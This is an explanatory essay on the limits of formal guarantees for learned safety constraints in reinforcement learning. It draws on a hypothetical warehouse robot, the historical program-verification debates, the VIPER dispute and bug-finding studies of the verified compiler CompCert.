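# How much assurance formal guarantees about learned safety constraints provide

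## What a formal guarantee is and what a learned safety constraint is

A formal guarantee is a theorem that a system has a stated property, provided that stated assumptions hold. Engineers have long proved such theorems about operating systems, compilers and cryptographic code. Researchers also prove them in safe reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error to do a task well while staying within safety limits. Sometimes a person specifies these limits, and sometimes a program infers them from data, such as recordings of people behaving safely. A limit inferred from data is called a learned safety constraint.

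The planning paper *CARVS* (2026) describes fulfilment centres where human workers pick and pack goods while mobile robots carry plastic totes between the aisles and the packing stations. Suppose a company wants its robots to stay out of certain patches of floor, such as the strip behind the packing benches where people step back without looking, or a corner where forklifts reverse. Nobody has a complete list of these patches, so the company records forty hours of experienced staff driving the robots by remote control, and a learning program works out which areas the drivers avoided. The vendor then sells the robot with a theorem that it will avoid those areas too. This example is invented, but *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) names warehouse operations among the safety-critical uses where engineers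 find constraints hard to write by hand.

The vendor's theorem should raise a buyer's confidence in the robot that actually drives around the building, but it doesn't prove that the robot is safe. How much confidence it should add depends partly on the mathematics and partly on how well earlier guarantees have held up once people relied on them.

### If the assumptions hold

Every formal guarantee has the form "if the assumptions hold, the property holds". For the robot, the assumptions might be that the floor plan stays the same and that the drivers kept out of every dangerous patch. The property is that the robot keeps out too. The mathematician proves that the property follows from the assumptions. If the recordings date from January and a manager moves the packing benches in March, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to that warehouse. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath,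 2026) argues that, for AI systems in general, a certificate covers only the properties that its specification expresses, and people and institutions still have to choose those properties.

A guarantee is not defective just because it depends on assumptions. seL4 is an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls everything else on a computer) with a machine-checked proof of correctness. *What the Proofs Assume*, a page by seL4's developers, lists the proof's assumptions, including that about 340 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as advertised. The developers argue that a complete list is a strength, because a sceptic can then inspect a few small items instead of many thousands of lines. That seems right, as long as somebody does inspect them.

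The trusted computing base of a proof is everything that must work correctly for the proof to apply but that nobody has proved correct. The verification boundary separates the parts that a proof covers from the parts that people trust without one.

A guarantee can fail to hold in the real world because of a problem in any of six places: the specification, the model of the environment, the proof, the checker, the code or the deployment.

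The specification is the precise statement of the property. It can differ from what people wanted, and this difference is called the specification gap. For instance, a theorem might concern the robot's centre point while a tote on top sticks out thirty centimetres over the line. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives a software example. OSS-Verify, a project of the AI company Anthropic and the firm Theorem, uses AI to prove that open-source libraries never crash when an existing test program calls them. In that example, a small library's test program opens a stream of data, reads from it once and closes it. The proof succeeds for every input up to 64 megabytes. But an ordinary program that reads twice from the same stream can read past the end of the data. Two 40-byte reads from a 64-byte stream, for example, overshoot by 16 bytes. The proof is correct, but it covers only one way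 of using the library, and a customer who sees the word "verified" will probably assume it covers them all.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for a family of cryptographic proofs, points out that a proof of a misstated theorem passes a proof checker but establishes nothing. Lim and colleagues conclude that, now that AI agents can write proofs with little effort, the hard part is deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it. This is even harder for a learned constraint, because a statistical procedure, rather than a person, produced the specification of the forbidden areas.

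Proofs also concern a mathematical model of the environment, and every simplification in that model is a modelling assumption, meaning a claim about the world, the data or the machine that the proof relies on without proving. For example, *CARVS* models warehouse traffic and assumes that robots and people do not collide, on the grounds that the robots reliably detect people nearby and that workers can step into the gap beside the shelving. This simplification is sensible in a paper about scheduling deliveries, but a safety theorem proved in the same model would not cover collisions between robots and people, which are the accidents the buyer most fears.

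The proof itself can also be wrong. Mathematicians make mistakes, and a proof on paper is only as reliable as the people who have checked it. A proof checker, a program that decides whether a formal proof is valid, removes most of that risk but adds a smaller one, because the checker can have bugs too. A soundness bug lets it accept a false statement as proved. Designers therefore try to keep the checker's trusted core, which is confusingly also called a kernel, very small. The seL4 developers consider a soundness bug a remote danger for their own proof and think its assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble.

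Even a correct proof may cover only an algorithm on paper. The robot runs a program that an engineer wrote from that algorithm and a compiler translated into machine instructions. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI coding agents wrote and verified, notes that an error in the compiler's translation would undo a guarantee that holds for the source code.

In deployment, the last stage, assumptions that were true at first can become false months later. The University of York, in a discussion of autonomous systems, therefore argues that a deployed system must keep checking whether its assumptions still hold, so that if visibility drops or the sensors become less reliable, it can detect the change and work out how it affects safe operation.

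### Rewards, costs and budgets

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program that makes the decisions. At each step it observes a state *s* (where the robot is, what it carries, who is near) and takes an action *a*. The policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and training is the search for a good policy. The reward *r* measures how well a step went, say 1 for each tote delivered. The cost *c* measures how unsafe the step was, say 1 for each second inside a forbidden patch and 0 anywhere else. The budget *d* is the most total cost the designer will accept over a run.

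Together these make up a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, treat as the standard formulation of the problem. The task is to find the policy π that will

> maximize E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … ]
>
> subject to E[ *c*₀ + γ*c*₁ + γ²*c*₂ + … ] ≤ *d*

Here *r*₀ and *c*₀ are the reward and cost at the first step, *r*₁ and *c*₁ those at the next, and so on. E is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, which vary because wheels slip and people move unpredictably. The expected discounted cost in the second line is usually written *J*c(π), so the constraint is *J*c(π) ≤ *d*.

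The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, a second in a forbidden patch counts as 1 if it happens now and about 0.37 if it happens a hundred steps from now. This keeps the total finite even if the robot runs forever, because the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. But if the robot takes one step per second, 95% of the weight falls in the first five minutes of a run, and a violation three hours into the shift counts for practically nothing. Designers can give later violations more weight by moving γ closer to 1, but this increases the errors discussed below.

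The budget also limits only the average cost over runs. Suppose it is 0.5. A robot that clips the edge of a forbidden patch for half a second on every run would meet it. So would a robot that stays out on 99 runs in 100 but begins the hundredth by standing behind the packing benches for over a minute, at a cost of 50. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the CMDP's guarantees as only statistical because the constraint does not prohibit individual violations.

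A designer can set a stricter constraint by requiring the cost to stay below a limit at every step. A robot arm's torque may need such a limit because exceeding it once can ruin the hardware. Kushwaha and colleagues note that algorithms often enforce these limits from outside the policy, for example with a shield, which blocks actions that a model of the environment marks as unsafe. Setting *d* to zero has a similar effect because costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if every cost is zero.

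### Learning the constraint, then training under it

In the textbook problem, the learner receives the cost function. The warehouse has only its recordings, so the learner must first infer a cost function from them, then train a policy that stays within the budget under that inferred function. Researchers call this inverse constrained reinforcement learning.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the procedure on a grid of squares. The program first plans a direct path from start to goal, with no constraint. The expert took a different path, so the program infers that the region its own path crossed and the expert avoided is off limits. It plans a new path that avoids this region, compares again, and repeats both steps until the paths match. The inference only works if the program has an accurate description of the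 expert's goal, and most of these methods assume that it does. If a driver took a longer route to chat with a colleague, and the robot had no information about that goal, it would wrongly infer that part of the shorter route was forbidden.

A small experiment shows roughly what to expect from a learned constraint. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor, which the researchers divided into one-foot squares. The algorithm correctly inferred from the paths alone that there was an obstacle in the middle. It missed some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three others as forbidden, but the squares it found were enough to make a walk through the obstacle unlikely. Finding the rest would have required a more sensitive setting, which risks wrongly marking more squares.

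More recordings do not always reveal the true constraint. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) notes that demonstrations cannot in general identify one exact constraint, because several cost functions can explain the same behaviour. If no driver had any reason to enter a corner, the data cannot show whether it is dangerous or merely out of the way. This is a problem of coverage, meaning how well the data include the situations that the deployed policy will meet. Realizability is a separate assumption that the true constraint lies in the class of functions the learner searches. If the program can represent only rectangles and the danger zone is a crescent, no amount of driving data will let it learn the exact zone. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) warns that using a bound where realizability fails can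 produce misleading confidence.

An error in the inferred cost passes into every theorem about the training step. Write *c* for the true cost and ĉ for the inferred one. The training theorem concerns *J*ĉ(π), the expected cost according to ĉ, while the people behind the packing benches care about *J*c(π). Yue and colleagues prove a bound which, for the expected cost of a whole run, amounts to

> | *J*c(π) − *J*ĉ(π) | ≤ (largest error in ĉ) / (1 − γ)

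If the two functions never differ by more than some amount at any step, their discounted sums differ by at most that amount times the total weight, 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can add 1 to the true expected cost, twice the whole budget in the example above. If the program misses a forbidden patch completely, the error there is 1 and the bound becomes 100, which is the cost of a robot that parks in the patch and never leaves. A bound is called vacuous when it is true but too loose to exclude any possible outcome.

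A more precise version of the same result weights each error by how often the policy visits the place where it occurs. This helps if the robot seldom goes near the missed patch. But training rewards fast delivery, so the robot will tend to cross the patch whenever doing so shortens a new route.

### Three kinds of theorem

Papers on these methods often prove several results side by side, and it is easy to credit one with the content of another.

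A convergence theorem establishes that the training algorithm settles on a policy, but not that the policy is good. The guarantee is still useful, because if the policy keeps changing, what the robot does depends on when the engineer stops training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, ran an established method on a toy problem with only two possible actions, and its policy kept swinging back and forth.

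An optimality theorem also guarantees that the algorithm converges to a policy whose reward is within some small ε of the most that any policy can earn while respecting the budget. This does not guarantee safety either. A robot that cuts through the forbidden strip may deliver more totes than any robot that goes around, and it would meet a requirement that covers only reward.

Constraint satisfaction is the claim that the policy stays within budget, *J*c(π) ≤ *d*, or more often within *d* + ε. Only this kind of theorem concerns safety directly. But a robot that never leaves its charger would satisfy the constraint, and Gopinath observes more generally that a limit on behaviour admits a system that refuses every useful task. Researchers therefore usually want both optimality and constraint satisfaction.

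For a widely used family of training methods, constraint-satisfaction guarantees typically hold for a mixture policy, as Lu and colleagues explain. The engineer stores every policy that training produced and draws one at random to run, so the constraint holds on average over the draw. If half the stored policies have a cost of 0 and the other half a cost of 1, the mixture exactly meets a limit of 0.5, but an engineer who installs the last policy may have installed one that exceeds it. Lu and colleagues prove their own results for the final policy, which people normally use. Most theoretical results cover the policy at the end of training, according to Kushwaha and colleagues, and safety during training typically needs further assumptions, such as a starting policy that is already safe.

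When the data are a random sample, a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, up to one in twenty of the sets of recordings the company might have collected could lead to a robot whose error exceeds ε.

The vendor's theorem might therefore be that, if the assumptions hold, the robot's expected discounted cost under the cost function inferred from the recordings is at most *d* + ε with probability at least 95%. In the brochure, the vendor will say that the robot avoids the areas your drivers avoid. An assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use, would have to justify each difference between the theorem and the brochure's claim.

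## The debate over whether programs can be proved correct

Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a proof can justify confidence in a program that people actually run. Most of them had in mind ordinary software with a specification written by a person. Their arguments also apply to the warehouse robot, some of them more strongly, because no person wrote its list of forbidden areas.

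### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification (proving that programs meet their specifications) was bound to fail. They expected the proofs to add nothing to anyone's confidence, rather than to be false, and based this on four claims.

The first is about mathematicians, who in their view do not believe a theorem just because somebody has written a proof. In the 1977 conference version of the paper, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis say that other mathematicians first read the theorem, referee it, discuss it, put it in their own words, generalize it, use it and connect it with other results. Readers find mistakes along the way, though sometimes slowly. Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Heawood found the flaw eleven years later.

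The second claim is that program proofs get no such treatment because they are long and dull. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof. Nobody will sketch a proof like that for a friend or borrow an idea from it.

The third claim is that the specification of a real program is often about as complicated as the program. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Somebody also has to turn informal requirements into a formal specification, and that step is itself informal. The fourth claim is that changing one line can break a program in ways nobody foresees, so a proof about an earlier version gives no reason to trust the current one.

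The claims about readers support the conclusion only if reading by other people is the only way to find errors in a proof. A story in the 1979 paper counts against that. American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results about the same mathematical object and exchanged proofs. Each group was keen to find the other's mistake, but neither could. The problem with specifications, by contrast, would remain even if everyone were eager to read program proofs.

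Communications of the ACM printed a batch of replies that November under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. In one, Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI International, compared programmers who only test their programs to geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by trying it on some diagrams. Lamport argued that a theorem either follows from the axioms or it doesn't, and that a general election can't settle which. His argument is right about truth, but De Millo and colleagues were writing about confidence, which a valid proof doesn't give to a buyer who can't tell that it is valid.

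Lamport's comparison with testing is the stronger part of the letter. A proof covers every case that the specification describes, including those that nobody tested. De Millo and colleagues answered that nobody had objective evidence that verification worked as well as ordinary testing. That was a fair complaint in 1979, because researchers could not start collecting such evidence until they had verified large programs, such as the C compiler CompCert.

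W. D. Maurer, of George Washington University, replied to the charge of dullness with a story about an eleven-line sorting program. A colleague could not work out why it always finishes. The program compares two neighbours in a list of 100 numbers. If they are in order, it moves one place forward. If they are not, it swaps them and moves one place back, unless it is already at the start, in which case it moves forward. Its position wanders up and down the list, so it isn't obvious that it ever reaches the end. Maurer was about a mile down the interstate when the answer came, and rushed back to the office to explain it. Let *I* be the current position and *U* the number of pairs, neighbouring or not, that are in the wrong order. The quantity to watch is

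> 2*U* − *I* + 99

The quantity is never negative while the program is still comparing. A step forward without a swap lowers it by 1. A swap lowers *U* by exactly 1, which lowers the quantity by 2. If the program then steps back, the quantity rises by 1, for a net fall of 1. If it steps forward, the quantity falls by 3 in total. Because the quantity is a whole number that falls every time and never drops below zero, the program must eventually stop.

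De Millo and colleagues thought the story supported their case. Sorting is compact and elegant, and they doubted that Maurer would take the same interest in a report-writing program inside a company's accounting package. They had a point, since most software is more like the accounting package.

Maurer had a stronger reply to the claim about small changes. Careless changes do break programs, but if a programmer has worked out why a change is correct, most of the old proof still holds, because each untouched subroutine still does what its own proof established. A program with a main part and *n* subroutines needs *n* + 1 proofs, and a change to one part should affect only some of them. Maurer admitted that proving programs correct was expensive, and offered to do it for a two-page cheque-printing program for about $10,000.

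That answer depends on the program having separate parts. If the warehouse company retrains its robot on new recordings, the training may change every number in the policy, leaving no unchanged subroutine to rely on. A theorem about the training method would not need a new proof, because it covers any policy the method produces, but someone still has to check that the new recordings satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

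### What machine checking changed

De Millo and colleagues thought that a fully automatic verifier to check the proofs was out of the question, and that trusting one would be blind faith anyway. Maurer compared trusting a verifier to trusting a compiler, since programmers rely on compilers without reading the machine code they produce. In 1979, Maurer could point to few examples, so trusting verifiers in the same way was still a hope.

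Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, could point to machine-checked proofs about optimizing compilers and parts of operating systems, and to formal proofs of famous theorems that ran to between 30,000 and 75,000 lines each. They take up the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's suggestion that proofs have always served both to certify that a statement is true and to explain why. A computer can do the certifying, leaving people to look for an explanation they can follow.

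Their example of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, shows why mathematicians wanted that help. Reviewers for a leading journal spent three years on the proof and believed it was correct, but they could not check it thoroughly, partly because it relied on so much computation. Hales then began a project to check it by computer. So the social process that De Millo and colleagues admired had proved insufficient in mathematics too.

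People who rely on machine-checked proofs still have to trust the checker. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, answered the worry that a faulty verifier might approve faulty proofs by pointing out that the verifier is a single program, so it is worth putting a great deal of work into verifying it. Part of the argument about social processes therefore still applies to the checker. Nobody will read 20,000 lines of proof about one company's payroll, but thousands of people may rely on the same checker, and they have good reason to examine it, argue about it and report its faults.

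De Millo, Lipton and Perlis have not withdrawn their original attack. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) admits to mixed feelings about that paper but stands by its point that proofs should explain as well as certify. He also asks who proves that the specification is correct. In June 2021, Lipton and De Millo discussed the paper in public with the computer scientist Harry Lewis. Gasarch (2021) reports two stories about specifications from that event in *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper*.

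Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, proved in a talk that a program sorted a list correctly, then pointed out that a program that printed only zeros would also have passed. The specification required the output to be in order but did not require it to contain the same numbers as the input. Lipton proved that a program met its specification and found that every possible program would have met it. Both proofs were correct, so no reader or checker would have found a mistake in them.

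Gasarch also quotes a later remark by Hoare, who had come to think that most serious software failures came from poor management or poor analysis of what the software needed to do, and seldom from the errors that proofs prevent. The remark deserves some weight because Hoare was a founder of the field and was conceding a limit to its usefulness. But he was judging the software of his time, and careful testing may have removed many of the errors that a proof would have caught.

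The slow progress in verification after 1979 is weaker evidence for the critics than it looks, because their paper was partly responsible for it. According to Gasarch, the paper led to funding cuts and put students off the field. Interest has since revived. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) attributes this partly to AI agents writing code that people do not fully understand. It concludes that the argument about social processes undermines one motive for verification but not its foundations.

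A reader of Gasarch's post suggested that machine learning is popular partly because developers can avoid the question of specification by supplying examples of what the program should do. Examples help with training, but a theorem still requires a precise property. For the warehouse robot, a learning program derives that property from the examples.

De Millo and colleagues objected, almost in passing, that agreement between a program and its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. This is too strict as a general rule. Even if a team repeatedly revises a specification after looking at the program, the proof is still worth having if somebody then reads the final version and finds that it describes what the customer wants. But the objection fits learned constraints well, because the robot trains under the same inferred cost function that its theorem is about. If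 the recordings never revealed the corner where forklifts reverse, neither the cost function nor the policy accounts for it, and their perfect agreement is no evidence that the robot is safe there.

### A proof and a physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) made a more radical objection in *Program verification*. He argued that people can verify an algorithm by deduction, because it is a logical structure, but cannot verify a program that way, because a running program is part of a chain of physical causes. People learn how physical things behave from experience, which never gives the certainty of a proof. For example, no theorem about the robot's code can rule out a cracked solder joint on the board that runs it.

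Ten computer scientists replied in a furious letter, which Communications of the ACM printed in March 1989 as *Editorial Process Verification*. They called Fetzer's article irresponsible and dangerous and complained that it attacked a parody, since no one in the field promised an absolute guarantee about how a program would behave on real hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, another founder of the field, had promised just that, if not in those words. He also restated his argument more clearly, saying that absolute verification is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, while relative verification applies to them but is not conclusive.

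Whether anyone had promised too much depended partly on the phrase "in any given environment". Hoare had written in 1969 that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. Fetzer discussed this sentence, as did Barwise (1989) in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, and the mathematician Richard Dudley then wrote in to say that the familiar version left out that phrase. Barwise replied that the phrase doesn't settle much, because computer scientists use "environment" both for a program's physical surroundings and for a mathematical object that represents them. Hoare's claim is plausible on the mathematical reading, but Fetzer has refuted it on the physical one.

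Fetzer's argument succeeds as a point about certainty, but it succeeds equally against every use of mathematics in engineering. Engineers calculate loads even though nobody can prove that a particular bridge will stand. Several of Fetzer's critics defended verification in ways that don't require the certainty he denied. Barwise reports that Bevier, Smith and Young described its aim as accurate prediction and argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is very small. Dobson and Randell treated a correctness proof as evidence that certain kinds of error are absent.

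Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a refutation, a few lines long, of the claim that nobody can ever verify a physical program. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is true whatever happens, a single step of logic proves that any real program meets it, so program verification is possible. This fairly answers the claim, but Lipton used the same trick, in his story about a specification that every program would have met, to show that a correct proof can be worthless. A buyer needs to know whether people can verify anything useful, and for that the specification has to rule out something that could happen.

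Barwise's own answer is the most useful in the exchange because he treats the question as one of degree rather than possibility. People who apply mathematics to the world prove theorems about a model of some part of it, and the theorems hold in the world to the extent that the model fits. Barwise called forgetting the difference between the model and the world the Fallacy of Identification. The fit is usually good for computers, because people designed them and understand how they work, but much worse for the surroundings in which computers operate. Many faults in finished programs arise because the designers did not foresee some situation or use. A good model of a user, which Barwise considers much harder to build than a model of the solar system, might need to include what she believes about the program, what she wants, and whether she can handle a mouse quickly.

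On this view, the robot's theorem has a strong part and a weak part, because engineers can describe very accurately how the processor carries out an instruction, but far less accurately when a tired packer will step backwards.

### Models and the world

McCarthy made the same distinction using the example of an air traffic control program that sequences planes waiting to land. One specification covers the messages the program sends, and requires that it clear a plane to land only after the previous plane has left the runway. Anyone with the program's text and the rules of the programming language can check this mathematically. Another specification is that the planes land safely, which also depends on whether the sensors and radio work and whether pilots follow instructions.

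McCarthy allowed that a proof can reach the second specification with the help of a theory of the world. Call the specification of the messages *S*, the safe landings *W*, and the theory of pilots, planes and sensors *T*. The argument then runs:

> the program meets *S*
>
> *S* and *T* together imply *W*

A proof checker can confirm both lines, but neither line establishes *T*. If an airport thinks there is a 5% chance that *T* is false on its runways, the two proofs alone cannot justify more than 95% confidence in *W*, however carefully anyone has checked them. The planes might still land safely when *T* is false, but the airport would need some other reason to expect that.

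Brian Cantwell Smith had set out the general problem four years earlier in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. He argued that a correctness proof relates a program to a model, but not the model to the world. His main example was the American early-warning system of 1960, which misidentified a rising moon as a massive missile attack, an incident Ladkin (1996) recounts in *Limiting Program Verification*. Smith asked what difference a proof of correctness would have made.

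A proof would probably have made no difference. If the designers had not thought about radar echoes from the moon, their specification would not have mentioned them, and a program that reported those echoes as missiles could have met it fully. If they had thought about them, they could have written a rule for them and tested it, with or without a proof. A proof would have helped against other faults in the same system, such as a calculation that overflowed when many objects appeared at once. Smith's argument therefore leaves plenty for verification to do, but it does mean that verification cannot show that a specification covers everything the radar might detect.

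Some of Fetzer's critics later made arguments similar to Smith's. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, was one of the ten signers of the 1989 letter against Fetzer. The blogger egdaylight quotes a later column in which Leveson blames unsafe requirements for virtually all accidents involving software and writes that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent. "Virtually all" may be too strong, but Leveson's acceptance of this limit on verification carries weight because she had publicly defended the field.

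### VIPER and the meaning of "proved"

The argument reached court in a dispute over VIPER, a British microprocessor. Researchers at a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern designed it in the 1980s for equipment in which a fault could kill people, and its promoters advertised a mathematical proof that the chip matched its specification.

VIPER's design was written at several levels of detail, from a description of what each instruction should do down to a circuit of logic gates. A complete proof would have needed to connect every level to the one below. Avra Cohn, a researcher at Cambridge, used a proof checker to connect the top two levels and part of the second to the third. For the step down to the gates, the designers relied on a systematic form of simulation. Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, who reviewed the work for NASA, concluded that the designers had verified VIPER in the traditional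 engineering sense, by extensive simulation and informal checking, but had not given a full formal proof.

Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed the technology, sued the Ministry in 1991, alleging that the claims about the proof had misled it. The company went into liquidation before the trial, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof. MacKenzie tells the story in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001).

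Cohn pointed out in her 1989 paper on proof in hardware verification that one cannot use logic to reason about a physical chip or a designer's intention, so a proof can only connect one description with another. Both sides of the quarrel over Fetzer wanted her support. The ten letter-writers recommended her report on VIPER as a technical reference, while Fetzer praised the 1989 paper for its sensitivity to the issues and noted with surprise that she rejected his analysis.

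Charter, the customer for VIPER, had heard the word "proved" applied to a series of steps, some supported by proofs and others by simulations. Its complaint didn't depend on the gap between mathematics and silicon, which is sometimes presented as the main lesson of VIPER. A buyer of the warehouse robot could have the same problem if the vendor proved something about the training algorithm, tested the code that implements it, and called both a guarantee. The remedy is to ask the vendor to list each step and the kind of evidence that supports it.

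### Guaranteed safe AI

The same dispute returned on a larger scale in 2024, when Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of powerful AI systems should aim for quantitative safety guarantees. Their plan has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. These components correspond closely to McCarthy's *T*, *W* and pair of proofs. The proposal makes the world model an explicit component to build and criticize, so its supporters are very unlikely to have committed Barwise's fallacy by accident.

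Andrew Dickson replied the same year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that a proof gives strong guarantees about symbols, but the threats that worry people most involve bodies, laboratories and societies, which nobody can model in enough detail. For example, no one has a model of the human body good enough to prove that a new drug is safe, so companies run clinical trials. Developers would also need precise data about the present state of whatever they modelled, and a guarantee about a physical machine would last only as long as somebody kept inspecting it.

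Defenders of the proposal can reasonably reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it is cautious. Suppose the warehouse engineers don't try to predict where people will walk and assume only that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second. The robot can stop within half a second, rolling 0.4 metres as it does so. A person can cover at most 1 metre in that time, so if the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 1.4 metres, it will stop before they touch, whichever way the person goes.

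The reply works well where a few easily listed physical quantities, such as speed and distance, determine the danger. Even there, its assumptions need checking, since people sometimes run and a sensor may miss someone behind a stack of totes. Caution can also make a robot less useful, because one that brakes for everybody within 1.4 metres may never get down a busy aisle. The method helps little where nobody knows which quantities to bound, as with a persuasive program that might harm the people who talk to it in ways that are hard to list. So Dickson's objection is strongest against the most ambitious uses of the proposal and fairly weak against warehouse robots.

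Progress in the kind of automated proof that OSS-Verify relies on has so far made the verifier easier to build, but it has helped less with the world model and the specification.

### What later practice answered

The argument that program proofs can't be trusted because they are unreadable has failed. De Millo and colleagues wrote that a verifier would never approve a real-life program, but checkers have since accepted proofs about the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler. People rely on those proofs although hardly anyone has read them line by line. The argument that small changes to a program undermine its proof has become an objection to the work involved. A checker can recheck the proof after every change and report where it breaks, so nobody has to assume that an earlier proof still holds. Somebody has to repair the broken proof, but AI agents are reducing that work.

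The arguments about specifications and models are as strong as they were in 1985, and better provers will not weaken them. People who disagreed about almost everything else came to agree on them. Maurer, who defended verification in 1979, divided it into a formal step and an informal one and insisted that neither was valid without the other. Lipton, who opposed him, was still asking about the informal step forty years later.

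For ordinary software, the informal step has an obvious method, which is to have somebody who knows the job read the specification and try to think of what it leaves out. Hoare's sorting specification was short enough for a listener to notice the missing requirement. A learned cost function may consist of a million numbers in a neural network, and a warehouse manager can't read those and notice that a corner is missing. The manager can try the function on particular patches of floor, but this is a form of testing and has the limits Lamport described.

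## Systematic searches for bugs in verified software

Several groups have collected some of the evidence that De Millo and colleagues found missing in 1979. These groups used random inputs, simulated crashes and months of reading code to try to break software that had a machine-checked proof. They found bugs in most of the software they tested, but nearly all of the bugs were outside the verification boundary.

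### Random programs for a verified compiler

A compiler bug may produce a program that runs normally but computes the wrong answer. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, looked for such bugs with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing one number that summarizes its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If the numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers, the odd one out is probably at fault.

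Comparing compilers' outputs only works if each test program has a single correct output. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer, and a compiler may handle them in any way. Csmith's programs avoid all of them, so a disagreement between compilers points to a bug.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Each commercial compiler failed within a few hours of testing.

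One of the 11 was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. Its first silent error came from this function:

> `int bar (unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }`

The expression `1 && x` has the value 1 if *x* is non-zero and 0 otherwise, as an ordinary signed integer. Since −1 is smaller than either, the function should always return 1, but CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors made it return 0. Comparing the two sides as unsigned numbers gives that result, because the bits that represent −1 then represent 4,294,967,295. Yang and colleagues found five more bugs like it. All six were in the front end, which reads the C text and works out the type of each expression. The proof did not cover this part of the compiler. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to include these type conversions, partly because of the bug reports.

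Two more bugs came from the mathematical description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction to move a pointer by −44,432 bytes, but the instruction stores that number in 16 bits and can't hold anything below −32,768. The description left out this limit, so the proof allowed the instruction. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it. An assembler that kept only the lowest 16 bits would have turned the number into +21,104 and moved the pointer the wrong way.

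Csmith found nothing else in CompCert except a handful of crashes. Yang and colleagues had designed Csmith mainly to find bugs in a compiler's middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. They found such bugs in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert, where the proof covers those stages. They spent about six CPU-years (the equivalent of one processor running for six years) testing CompCert, and by early 2011 Csmith could find no wrong translations in the version then under development. This is some of the best evidence that proofs work, but it doesn't cover all of C, since Csmith's programs contained no floating-point arithmetic, recursion or text strings.

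Later tests put a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, again without finding a wrong translation. A little arithmetic shows how much that is worth. If a compiler mistranslates a fraction *p* of such programs, the chance of seeing no failure in *N* independent tests is

> (1 − *p*)^*N*

For *N* = 1,000,000, the chance of seeing no failures drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 in a million. So each test gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in a million for programs like Csmith's. Programs that people write may be quite different. With their optimizers off, GCC failed only once in the first million programs, and LLVM's C compiler did not fail at all. CompCert's advantage over them at that setting was that it produced faster code. With their optimizers on, the ordinary compilers would be expected to get a few programs in a million wrong.

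### What CompCert still has to trust

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined everything that could make CompCert produce wrong code despite its proof. This includes the preprocessor and most of the steps that turn source text into a typed program. The proved part of CompCert ends with a list of instructions in memory, some of them shorthand for longer sequences, such as "copy this block". Unproved code expands the shorthand and prints the list as assembly text, which an outside assembler and linker turn into a program. The user also has to trust the proof assistant Coq, the tool that converts Coq definitions into a program, the compiler for that program, and the descriptions of C and of each processor.

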